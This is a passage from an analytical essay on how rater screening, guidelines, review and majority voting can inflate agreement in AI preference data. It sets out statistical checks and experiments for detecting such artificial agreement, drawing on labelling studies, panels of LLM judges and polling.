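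Bai and colleagues avoided one cause of artificial agreement by not telling raters what "harmless" meant, but their crowd was small. When they looked for the most prolific workers, they found that about 20 people had supplied roughly 80 per cent of the data, and they chose whom to keep working with from this group. All the Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States and held Amazon's "Masters" qualification. A few people with similar backgrounds can interpret "harmless" in the same way without being given a definition.

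Coyne argues that Anthropic reduced its workers' independence by discussing hard cases with them on the messaging service Slack. Bai and colleagues describe the Slack channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. If the channel served only those purposes, it would have had little influence on the workers' judgements.

### Qualification tests since 2023

Later projects usually test candidates against an answer key before they label data for the project. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, describes four tests. One covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and another required candidates to write replies. A test with 42 questions covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers. Another had 31 questions, and candidates had to agree with the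 team's preferences on more than 26.

That last rule is strict. A candidate who would agree with the team on 90 per cent of such questions in the long run has an 81 per cent chance of passing. The chance falls to 23 per cent for someone who would agree on 80 per cent, and to 5 per cent for someone who would agree on 73 per cent, the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about summaries. Meta's questions must have been easier to agree on than those summaries, or almost nobody would have passed. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers disclose, links the tests to people who wrote model replies for Meta and finds it unclear whether people who compared replies also took them.

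Smaller projects have published similar rules. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural AI replies sound in 47 languages, tested raters on items the researchers had labelled themselves and retrained anyone who scored below the pass mark of 80 per cent. The expert raters took the tests with English examples, even for categories such as local tone. The tests could therefore show whether a rater understood the categories, but not whether the researchers' idea of a suitable tone holds in, say, Korean.

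*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that only raters who agreed with expert labels often enough could move on to real work. Controversial and toxic prompts went only to specially trained raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute. The pool was therefore narrowest on the subjects where the public is most likely to disagree.

To rate images for *HPSv3* (2025), a model that predicts which of two images people prefer, candidates had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The researchers then gave raters no fixed standard, because taste is subjective, but the test had already selected people whose taste was close to the artists'.

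The same tension appears in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for which 16 raters chose the better of two long research reports. The guideline deliberately gave no fixed weights to the qualities of a report, so that the data would capture how people trade them off. But raters first had to agree with at least 80 per cent of the gold labels and pass an interview with the lead rater. The gold-label test would have removed careless candidates, but if the gold items involved real trade-offs rather than one clearly better report, it also selected people who make those trade-offs as the researchers do.

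| Project | Who supplied the answers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Meta's team | 80% in one test, more than 26 of 31 in another |
| *MENLO* | The researchers | 80%, with retraining below that |
| *HPSv3* | 20 professional artists | 16 of 20 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Gold labels | 80%, plus an interview |

Pass marks of about 80 per cent are common, but the same mark can be lenient or strict depending on how many of the questions reasonable people disagree on.

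A project can also screen mainly for effort. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset meant to capture varied preferences. In the training phase, 9.4 per cent of tasks were attention tests, and the project removed anyone who failed two or more. Later, raters had to explain 28 per cent of their choices in writing, and the project removed those who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. In all, it removed more than 350 raters. These are better grounds for removal than dissent, although reviewers may judge an explanation more kindly if they agree with the choice.

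### Working through vendors

When a developer hires raters through a vendor, the vendor trains and manages them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which Chalkidis quotes, states that "data work platforms" are responsible for engaging and managing the workers, who choose between outputs and test models for weaknesses. The May 2025 documentation for Claude 4 contains a similar statement.

Vendors can add their own instructions. The vendor for *MENLO* prepared a video, clarification documents and practice quizzes, and raters had to pass the vendor's quizzes before they took the researchers' tests. An outsider would need both the vendor's material and the researchers' guideline to understand why these raters agreed.

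Rules about skipping items also affect agreement. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip items that required expertise they lacked. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that raters of Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They worked for GlobalLogic, the contractor whose consensus meetings one rater described as bullying. Google replied that raters also judge things like style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

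Google has a point, since a rater who knows no medicine can still judge whether a medical answer is clear. But that rater can offer only a non-attitude about which of two answers is more accurate. Letting such raters skip items produces fewer labels, but a larger share of them come from people who understand the item.

### One contested comparison, from candidates to reward model

Suppose raters compare two answers to the tenant. One suggests posting the landlord's name and address in a neighbourhood group, and the other suggests sending a formal letter, then going to small-claims court. Of the people who apply to be raters, 60 per cent prefer the letter and 40 per cent prefer the post. The company's guideline favours the letter. The figures in this example are invented, but each step resembles something developers or raters have described.

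**Screening.** To pass, candidates must answer at least 16 of 20 test questions correctly. Three questions are about publishing private details. By the company's key, candidates who prefer the letter get all three right, and those who prefer the post get all three wrong. Every candidate has a 90 per cent chance of giving the company's answer on each of the other 17 questions. About 98 per cent of those who prefer the letter pass, compared with 48 per cent of those who prefer the post, which leaves the pool split 75 to 25 in favour of the letter.

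The guideline includes a worked example in which a reply that reveals a home address loses to another reply. One in five of the raters who still disagree follows the example.

**Review.** A reviewer sends back choices that conflict with the guideline, and half of the raters who still preferred the post change their answer.

**Majority vote.** Three raters judge each comparison, and the company keeps the answer that at least two of them gave.

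Suppose the company collects many comparisons like this one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that fits the data is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the letter's share to the post's share.

| Stage | Letter | Post | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 60% | 40% | 0.4 |
| After screening | 75% | 25% | 1.1 |
| After the worked example | 80% | 20% | 1.4 |
| After review | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
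| After majority votes | 97% | 3% | 3.5 |

The reward model would learn that people choose the letter 97 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the original candidates would have favoured it only 65 per cent of the time, so most of the increase comes from the earlier steps. The result suits a company that wants its privacy policy followed, but it overstates the candidates' own preference for the letter by 37 percentage points.

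Projects differ in which of these steps they use. OpenAI's early projects mostly collected one label per comparison, so they usually took no majority vote. A single label hides any disagreement about that comparison. Over thousands of similar comparisons, though, the minority's choices stay in the data, and the reward model can learn a smaller gap between the two responses' scores. OpenAI's researchers point out that extra labels would help identify where raters disagree, if the project keeps each vote.

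Other projects drop comparisons that seem uncertain. Bai and colleagues excluded choices that workers marked with the weakest strength of preference, and gave all the others equal weight. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the letter and 40% prefer the post. If a tenth of those who prefer the letter and half of those who prefer the post have only a weak preference, that rule would turn 60 to 40 into 73 to 27. If the minority felt more strongly than the majority, the rule would shift the data toward the minority.

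*HPSv3* has a much stricter rule. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair of images, and the researchers trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95 per cent. If confidence means the share of raters who agreed, even 18 out of 19 is too low, so only unanimous pairs qualify. Nine raters would agree unanimously on a pair that divides people 60 to 40 only about once in 100 times. The rule would therefore remove nearly all such pairs from the training data, and the model's predictions for them would be based on pairs on which everyone agreed.

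Even a reward model that has learned the true 60–40 split can produce a chatbot that nearly always gives the same advice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, training raises the reward model's score but subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original language model. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds between two replies by

e^(score gap / β).

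The researchers set β at 0.05 for their main models. If two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.405, the odds at the optimum are about 3,300 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring reply. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes in that direction, so a chatbot's consistency is poor evidence that its raters agreed.

### What companies disclose

Chalkidis examined public documents on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey covers releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025 and grades each on ten questions, including how the company selected raters and whether it filtered their labels. High-quality information was available only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. For later versions, disclosure declined substantially or stopped.

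For GPT-4 and later models, Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI selects or prepares raters. The Gemini documents mention considering diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but don't make clear whether these included preference data. They also give no details of training or screening. The Gemma and Qwen documents don't cover rater selection. These grades are one person's judgement, and a company may have careful procedures that it doesn't describe.

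Secrecy between competitors is an obvious explanation, but Chalkidis suggests others. Recent reports focus on new abilities such as reasoning and tool use, and companies may have little new to say about human feedback. They may also use less of it, since most of the training data for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 comes from models, according to the reports on them. Some recent documents don't make clear whether human preference data was used at all.

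*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) also found less openness. The average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new indicators and included some companies for the first time. But most of the companies scored in both years did worse, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

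The index covers the instructions a developer gives people who produce data, how it pays them, where they live and what protections they have. None of its 100 indicators directly covers how often raters agreed or how many the company removed. A company could therefore get full marks without outsiders being able to tell how its raters came to agree.

Some developers have published information about their raters, but it is incomplete. OpenAI published the final instructions for InstructGPT, but raters had also worked under earlier versions. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 project, but each records only a chosen and a rejected reply, so the data doesn't show which choices were close. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that more than 350 people were removed. Such disclosures are rare, and this one would be more informative alongside the choices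 those people made before they were removed.

An outsider would need several records to reconstruct what happened to the landlord comparison: the screening questions and the number of candidates who failed, each version of the guideline with its dates, and the labels from before review. Developers rarely publish any of these. With only the final labels, an outsider would see that 97 per cent favour the letter, but could not find out that 40 per cent of the candidates had preferred the post.

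## Signs of artificial agreement in data already collected

Individual votes are more useful than final labels for working out why the landlord comparison looked so one-sided, especially if the project also recorded who cast each vote, when, and under which reviewer. Five calculations on these records can reveal signs of artificial agreement by comparing the votes with what independent raters would have produced. Any of them can give an alarming result for an innocent reason, so a bad result is only a reason to look more closely.

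### How many independent raters the pool is worth

A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish shows how much evidence a pool loses when its raters tend to make mistakes on the same replies:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. ρ is 0 if one rater's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if raters always err together. With ρ at 0.3, ten raters carry as much information as 10/3.7 = 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred carry as much as 3.3. However many raters are added, the equivalent number of independent raters never exceeds 1/ρ.

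Survey researchers use the same formula for interviewer effects. People who talk to the same interviewer tend to give slightly similar answers, perhaps because of how she reads the question or reacts to a reply. Here ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between interviewers, and n is the number of interviews each interviewer conducts. If ρ is only 0.02 and an interviewer talks to 50 people, her 50 interviews give about as much information as 25 independent ones.

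Eckman and colleagues point out that in labelling, the rater takes the interviewer's place. Raters usually produce far more labels than an interviewer conducts interviews, so a small ρ reduces the effective sample size more. Suppose 20 raters supply 500 labels each and ρ is again 0.02. The 10,000 labels then give about as much information about the overall share of harmful replies as 900 independent labels would. Anthropic's 2022 project was roughly like this, with about 20 people supplying most of the data.

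Raters who share a reviewer, a batch or a vendor can agree more with one another than with other raters. When several raters judge each reply, an analyst can check for this by scoring each "harmful" vote 1 and each "safe" vote 0, then subtracting the reply's average score from each vote. The analyst then correlates the remainders, first for pairs of raters who share a reviewer and then for pairs who don't. The two correlations should be compared with each other rather than with zero, because subtracting the average pushes both slightly below zero when raters are independent. If the correlation is clearly higher for pairs who share a reviewer, the reviewer may be steering them. But if the vendor grouped raters by country or language, they may agree because they are alike.

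The clearest measurements come from panels of LLM judges, because researchers have tested them on items with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two replies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping.

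| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges (ρ) was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. One could look for the same kind of gap between reviewers. Kohli found almost no difference between same-family and cross-family judges, so using judges from different companies does not guarantee independence.

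Shared errors also make unanimity less reliable. Kohli's nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9 per cent. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

Judges' errors may correlate because some items are hard for everyone. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression". Two careful raters might both mark it unverifiable, although it is false, without any contact or shared influence. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that had divided people to a similar degree. The average correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty of that kind explains little of the original correlation.

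Kohli also reports on simulated panels of ten people, made by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 that people had given each item. These panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, which implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.17. Kohli takes this to suggest that the problem is specific to language models. But random drawing removes any influence the people had on one another, so the figures show only how far difficulty reduces the effective number. They are a useful baseline for the judges, but not evidence that human raters are independent.

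The effective number measures independence, not accuracy. On 400 comparisons, the majority verdict of the three leading models in the table was right 93 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the ten small ones, though the small models' figure counts ties as errors. An average ρ can also hide a bloc, so the whole table of pairs is worth checking. If three raters out of ten always err together and the other seven are independent, the average is only 0.07, yet those three can decide every close vote. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group, the measured correlation could fall while majority verdicts became less reliable.

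Dependence among votes matters most when someone uses them to claim that one system beats another. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 comparisons from one dataset. The difference was significant in 79 per cent of the draws when they counted every judge's vote as a separate observation, but in 52 per cent when they counted each comparison once.

### More unanimity than the split allows

If a share p of the population would call a reply harmful, n independent raters will be unanimous with probability

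pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

A project can test for artificial agreement by comparing its original raters with a fresh pool from the same population, who judge alone and have not seen the earlier labels, suggestions or feedback. Suppose the fresh pool splits 70–30 on each of 100 replies. Five independent raters would be unanimous on each reply 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 17 per cent of the time, or on about 17 of the 100, and chance would rarely take the number above 25. If the original five raters were unanimous on 45, something other than the replies made them agree.

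Without the fresh pool, the same count is very weak evidence of artificial agreement. Five raters who judged independently could be unanimous on 59 per cent of a batch if nine people in ten would give the same answer on each reply. They could also reach 59 per cent on replies that would split people 70–30, if they let a domineering colleague settle half of them and judged the rest independently.

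Even with a fresh pool, the expected number of unanimous replies has to be calculated reply by reply, not from the average split. If half the replies split 90–10 and half split 50–50, the average is 70–30, but five independent raters will be unanimous on 33 per cent of them, not the 17 per cent expected if every reply split 70–30. A small fresh pool can also make the estimate too high. Ten fresh raters will often split 8–2 or 9–1 on a reply whose true split is 70–30, and putting the observed shares into the formula predicts 25 per cent unanimity on average. A better method, which gives the correct 17 per cent on average, is to take every possible group of five among the ten fresh raters, calculate the share of groups that are unanimous, and average over replies.

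In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), new raters labelled sentence pairs from MNLI, a widely used dataset, and disagreed even on the 12 pairs that had received full agreement in the original. Agreement should be expected to drop when items are selected for unanimity and then relabelled, even if the original raters were under no pressure. If 90% of raters would give an item one label and 10% another, five raters will still be unanimous more often than not. Evidence of pressure would have to come from the number of unanimous items in a whole batch.

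### Samples that resemble each other too closely

Independent samples should differ a little even if nothing has changed between them. If the true share is p and each sample contains n judgements, the variance of the share between samples should be about

p(1 − p)/n.

The best-known use of this test is on pollsters, whom critics suspect of herding, or adjusting their results to match those of their competitors. In a tied race, the lead in a random sample of 1,000 voters has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so about 57 per cent of polls should show a lead of less than 2.5 points for either candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the poll analyst Nate Silver counted 249 swing-state polls and found that 193 of them, or 78 per cent, were that close. Prospect reported that Silver put the odds of random samples bunching so tightly at one in 9.5 trillion.

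The political scientists Josh Clinton and John Lapinski saw the same pattern. On NBC Boston's website, they argued that a pollster with an odd-looking result has strong incentives to choose a weighting scheme that brings the result closer to other polls, because an outlier that proves wrong can hurt the pollster's reputation and lose it money. Political Wire's *There should be a broader range of poll results* (2024) also quotes their less damaging explanation, that pollsters may be adjusting their data so similarly that the results bunch together without anyone copying.

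Weighting by past vote can explain much of the agreement. Suppose half the electorate voted for each party last time, and 95 per cent of each half will do so again. A pollster who weights the sample so that past votes split evenly removes most of the chance variation in whom the poll reached. The remaining variation comes from how many people in the sample switch, and the variance of each party's share falls from 0.25/n to 0.0475/n, where n is the sample size. The standard deviation of the lead drops from 3.2 points to 1.4, and 93 per cent of honest polls would show a lead below 2.5 points. Silver's count was lower, at 78 per cent, so his odds are weak evidence of herding unless we know how the pollsters weighted.

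Wang (2024) made this objection on election day in *Herding, or judgment?*, warning that reweighting is easily mistaken for herding. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) later agreed that the polls varied unusually little, but its tests found no evidence of herding. It thought that the broader use of political variables in sampling and weighting had probably reduced the spread.

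This rules out copying among the pollsters, but their agreement could still be misleading. A shared weighting scheme produces agreement much as a shared guideline does, and if the electorate has changed in a way the weighting variables miss, all the polls will be wrong in the same direction.

The same calculation works for batches of labels. Suppose a vendor delivers 20 batches of 400 replies, and about 30 per cent of each batch is marked harmful. If the batches were random samples, that share should have a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. A standard deviation of only 0.8 points may mean that someone is working to a quota, or that a reviewer is sending back batches that look unusual. It may also mean that the vendor gave every batch the same mix of replies. If each batch contained 100 plainly harmful replies, 260 plainly safe ones and 40 contested ones that divide raters evenly,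 independent raters would also produce a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The company should find out how the vendor assembled the batches before suspecting anyone.

The ratio of observed to expected variance can also be above 1, in which case it measures the dependence in Kish's formula. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times and used this ratio to find that the ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. For the most correlated model, doubling the ratings to twenty would have raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. Raters who influence each other within a batch make batches differ more, while adjustment towards a common target makes them differ less. If both happen, the effects can cancel out and leave a ratio near 1.

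### Raters who agree with each other more than with themselves

If a project has asked raters to judge some items twice, it can compare their agreement with their self-consistency. Suppose rater i calls a given reply harmful with probability p_i, rater j does so with probability p_j, and every answer is independent once we know the reply. The chance that i gives the same answer twice is p_i² + (1 − p_i)², and likewise for j. The chance that i and j agree is p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j). Taking the second quantity from the average of the first for the two raters leaves

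average self-consistency − agreement = (p_i − p_j)².

Apart from sampling error, independent raters can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves on average. If one rater calls a reply harmful 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, their average self-consistency is 67 per cent and their agreement is 58 per cent. The gap is the square of the difference between their rates, 0.3² = 0.09, so it can't be negative. The rule still holds after averaging over many replies of varying difficulty, which makes it less vulnerable than the other calculations to a mix of easy and hard items.

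Suppose two raters agree on 88 per cent of replies, but each repeats their own answer only 75 per cent of the time when rating the same reply again. Some influence in a shared session, such as a conversation or a suggested label that later changed, must have moved their answers together.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities in *Consistency is Key*. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. Earlier raters had disagreed about every item.

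| Task | Agreement between raters | Self-consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 points |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 points |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 points |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |

Raters agreed with themselves more than with each other in every task, as they should when working alone. On offensive language, two raters disagreed about 31.7 per cent of items, and a single rater changed their own answer on 25.6 per cent. Two raters with identical leanings would therefore have disagreed on about a quarter of the items, and differences between people added only about six percentage points.

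People are no more consistent when they judge chatbot replies. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of replies and repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 per cent of the repeated comparisons, and in 59 per cent of those where their first preference had been slight. A project that reported 85 per cent agreement on similar comparisons would need to explain why its raters agreed with each other more often than these participants agreed with themselves. With so few comparisons, though, the 68 per cent figure could easily be off by ten points.

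If two raters independently score texts on a scale, the correlation between their scores should not exceed the square root of the product of their self-correlations, meaning each rater's correlation with their own earlier scores. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports a case that seems to break this rule. Raters scored 1,000 Estonian texts for subjectivity from 0 to 100, and two of them rescored 250 texts four months later. Their self-correlations were 0.58 and 0.42, which gives a limit of 0.49, but their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68.

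Collusion is an unlikely explanation. Gailit and colleagues had chosen 220 of the 250 texts because the first scores diverged sharply, so those scores contained far more than the usual share of slips and odd readings. That lowered the correlation between each rater's old and new scores, but it did not affect the comparison between the two raters' new scores. The two raters had correlated at 0.63 on the full set of texts, so their new correlation of 0.68 was about normal for them. The raters' idea of subjectivity may also have shifted in four months. A fair comparison needs repeated items chosen without looking at the first answers.

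A new guideline between sessions has a similar effect, because everyone changes their answers together. Abercrombie and colleagues mention that public values could also shift between two distant sessions, as they did after the #MeToo movement. The calculation can also miss real dependence. Raters who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are, and raters who copy the same suggestion in both sessions will agree with themselves as well as with each other.

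### Sudden jumps in agreement

A sudden rise in agreement gives investigators a date to look into. Suppose two raters agreed on a share a₁ of m₁ replies before the date and a₂ of m₂ replies after it. The rise, measured in standard errors, is

z = (a₂ − a₁) / √(a₁(1 − a₁)/m₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/m₂).

If agreement rose from 71 to 84 per cent, with 500 replies in each period, the increase is far too large to be due to chance (z is about 5). But the second batch may have been easier, or the raters may have improved with practice.

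Breaking down the figures helps. Suppose the company had just added the rule that posting a home address is always harmful, and 200 of the 500 replies in each period involved private details.

| | Before the new rule | After the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 replies with private details | 62% | 96% |
| 300 other replies | 77% | 76% |
| All replies | 71% | 84% |

Practice or an easier batch would probably have raised agreement on the other replies too, so the rule is the likely cause. The numbers can't show whether the rule cleared up a confusion or overrode an opinion, so someone has to read it to find out.

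If agreement rose when raters were removed, the project can recalculate the earlier agreement without those raters, as a Delphi moderator can when experts drop out. Removing the same number of raters at random, as Fleisig and colleagues did, gives a useful comparison because it changes average agreement only by chance. If agreement rose when a review stage began, the project can use the labels from before review to check whether the raters or the reviewers produced the rise.

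Timestamps can provide further evidence. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral or one of two rarer categories. Agreement fell from a κ of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of κ corrects for chance in the same way as Bennett's S. Agreement on a tweet also depended heavily on how close together in time the three students had labelled it.

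| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues treat close timing as a predictor of quality. They say the students worked independently and could not see one another's labels. But three people who each spend 10 to 20 seconds on a tweet soon drift more than a minute apart unless something keeps them synchronized. The students may have been sitting together, and if they were also talking, that would explain their near-perfect agreement on the mood of 901 tweets.

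The pattern could have an innocent explanation. The early batches came soon after training, when the students were fresh and finished each batch within days. Later batches overlapped with exams, and two of the three students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, a possible sign of fatigue. Comparing closely timed tweets with the others in the same batch would better distinguish the two explanations, and the researchers have published the timestamps needed to do this.

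Eckman and colleagues recommend routinely keeping such process data, including the time spent on each item and any changes of answer. A company that searches these records for suspicious reviewers at the usual 5 per cent significance level will flag two or three of every 50 honest ones by chance.

### When ten votes are weaker than three

Each of these calculations yields a degree of suspicion. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out how much a small suspicion should matter to someone looking at a unanimous vote. Suppose a reply is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and that each rater is right 80 per cent of the time. There is a 5 per cent chance that somebody steered all the raters to "harmful", in which case they say "harmful" whatever the reply contains. After n unanimous votes for "harmful", the probability that the reply really is harmful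 is

(0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.10).

| Unanimous votes | Confidence if steering is impossible | Confidence with a 5% chance of steering | Chance that someone steered the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 10% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | 55% | 90% |

Confidence that a reply is harmful peaks at three unanimous votes and then falls. As more identical votes arrive, they become better evidence of steering than of harm, and a steered vote contains no information about the reply. Ten independent raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time will all be right only about one time in nine, while steered raters always agree.

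Gunn and colleagues apply this to police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. They add a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. With these figures, the probability of guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 per cent. They see the same intuition in the Talmud, which required the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, to acquit a defendant it unanimously found guilty.

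In the example with ten raters, a single "safe" vote would prove that nobody had steered everyone, and a nine-to-one vote would raise confidence above 99.99 per cent. Both results assume that steering never fails. If steered raters say "harmful" only 90 per cent of the time, ten "harmful" votes out of ten give 87 per cent confidence and nine out of ten give 93, so the dissenting vote still helps, but much less. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real bias varies in strength, and that the result depends heavily on how common each strength is.

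The result also depends on how hard the reply is to judge. If raters are right 99 per cent of the time, as they might be about instructions for building a bomb, unanimity is expected. Confidence is then about 95 per cent with either three votes or ten. Unanimity is suspicious only on items where independent people would usually have disagreed, and identifying those items again requires a fresh pool of raters or other outside evidence.

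### Causes that leave no trace in the votes

All of these calculations compare things such as two reviewers, two sessions or two dates, so they can't detect agreement produced by a guideline that every rater followed from the first day. Suppose the guideline has always listed posting a home address as harmful. Raters will apply the rule in both sessions, so their self-consistency will be as high as their agreement. A new pool of raters with the same guideline will be just as unanimous. Even the error correlations will look fine, because the people who wrote the guideline usually also wrote the answers that define an error.

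A misreading that all the raters share is equally hard to detect. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling teams. They warn that raters may agree while misunderstanding the concept, or following an ambiguous instruction, in the same way. They distinguish reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it captures what it is supposed to. Agreement is mainly evidence of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about repeated questions, which is that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency.

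A narrow pool goes undetected in the same way. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of the platform's users call the landlord reply harmful, although the country is evenly divided. Even if they judged alone, without suggestions, reviewers or pressure, a fresh pool from the same platform would again split 70–30. Comparing agreement within and between groups, as GRASP does, can reveal differences among the people who took part, but it can't show how those who never joined would have voted. To find out whether the agreement depends on the wording or on the pool, someone has to change one of them and collect new labels.

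## Experiments that show whether agreement would survive

An experiment on agreement changes one condition, such as the wording of the guideline, and keeps everything else the same, including the replies. The auditor randomly assigns raters to the old or new condition, then checks whether raters in the new condition agree with each other about as often as those in the old one, and whether the two groups give the same answers. Both checks are necessary because two groups can each agree closely while one mostly says "harmful" and the other mostly says "safe".

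### Other wordings, examples and suggestions

The company can run a split-ballot experiment to test whether a rule produced the agreement about the landlord. Half the raters keep the rule that posting a home address is always harmful. The other half get a definition that mentions harm to third parties but not addresses. The question has to mean the same thing under both wordings, or even people with firm views will answer differently.

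High agreement when a task is repeated does not show that agreement would survive a change in the task's design. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used to test screen layouts. Their twelve task designs varied the arrangement of the questions about hate speech and offensive language, the number of tweets per prompt, and whether the model had to state its confidence. A model's labels agreed with a median κ of 0.91 when it repeated the same design, but only 0.76 between designs. The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent, depending on the model and the design.

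Task design affects both people and language models, but in different ways. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the share that models called offensive by nearly 3. A company therefore can't test its guideline on a language model and assume that human raters would react the same way. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two defensible designs on the same items. This can show that the labels depend on the design, but not how much they could change.

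A project can use the same raters to test the worked examples by crossing two wordings with two sets of examples. A quarter of the raters see each combination, so every rater contributes to both comparisons. Chiang and Lee compared instructions with and without examples. Swapping the examples can reveal more than removing them, because raters who follow the set they were given will agree within each group and disagree between groups.

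Examples that mark the ends of a scale should be tested the same way. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Everyone saw the same two anchors, a question about the weather at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100. If the example at 100 had been milder, people might have scored the prompts in between higher, putting more of them above 50. Giving the milder example to a random half of the raters would measure the effect.

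To test whether machine suggestions produce agreement, researchers can hide them from some raters, as Schulz and colleagues did. Without telling the experts, they also mixed 50 texts the experts had already labelled into a later batch. In teaching, the two assisted experts matched their own earlier labels with alphas of 0.77 and 0.64, about 0.70 on average, but matched each other at 0.76 in that phase. The two unassisted experts matched their own labels at 0.72 and 0.70 and each other at 0.66. The assisted pair agreed with each other more than they agreed with themselves on average, which suggests that something, most likely the suggestions, moved their labels closer together. The evidence is thin because it comes from four people, and some of the earlier labels date from before anyone received suggestions, which could have lowered the assisted pair's self-consistency. The assisted experts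 in medicine showed no such pattern.

### Private answers and flat pay

To measure the effect of discussion, a project can have raters label every reply in private, then discuss a random half of the replies they disagreed on. They reconsider the other half alone, since people sometimes change their minds without discussion. Everyone then labels again in private, so that a rater who gave way in the discussion can return to her own view.

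Lee and colleagues' protocol covers much of this, since raters label alone before each recorded discussion. The researchers fix the number of rounds and the target for agreement in advance. They estimated that κ has a margin of error of about 0.1 with 50 items and 0.05 with 400, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.62 on a batch of 50 could easily be due to chance.

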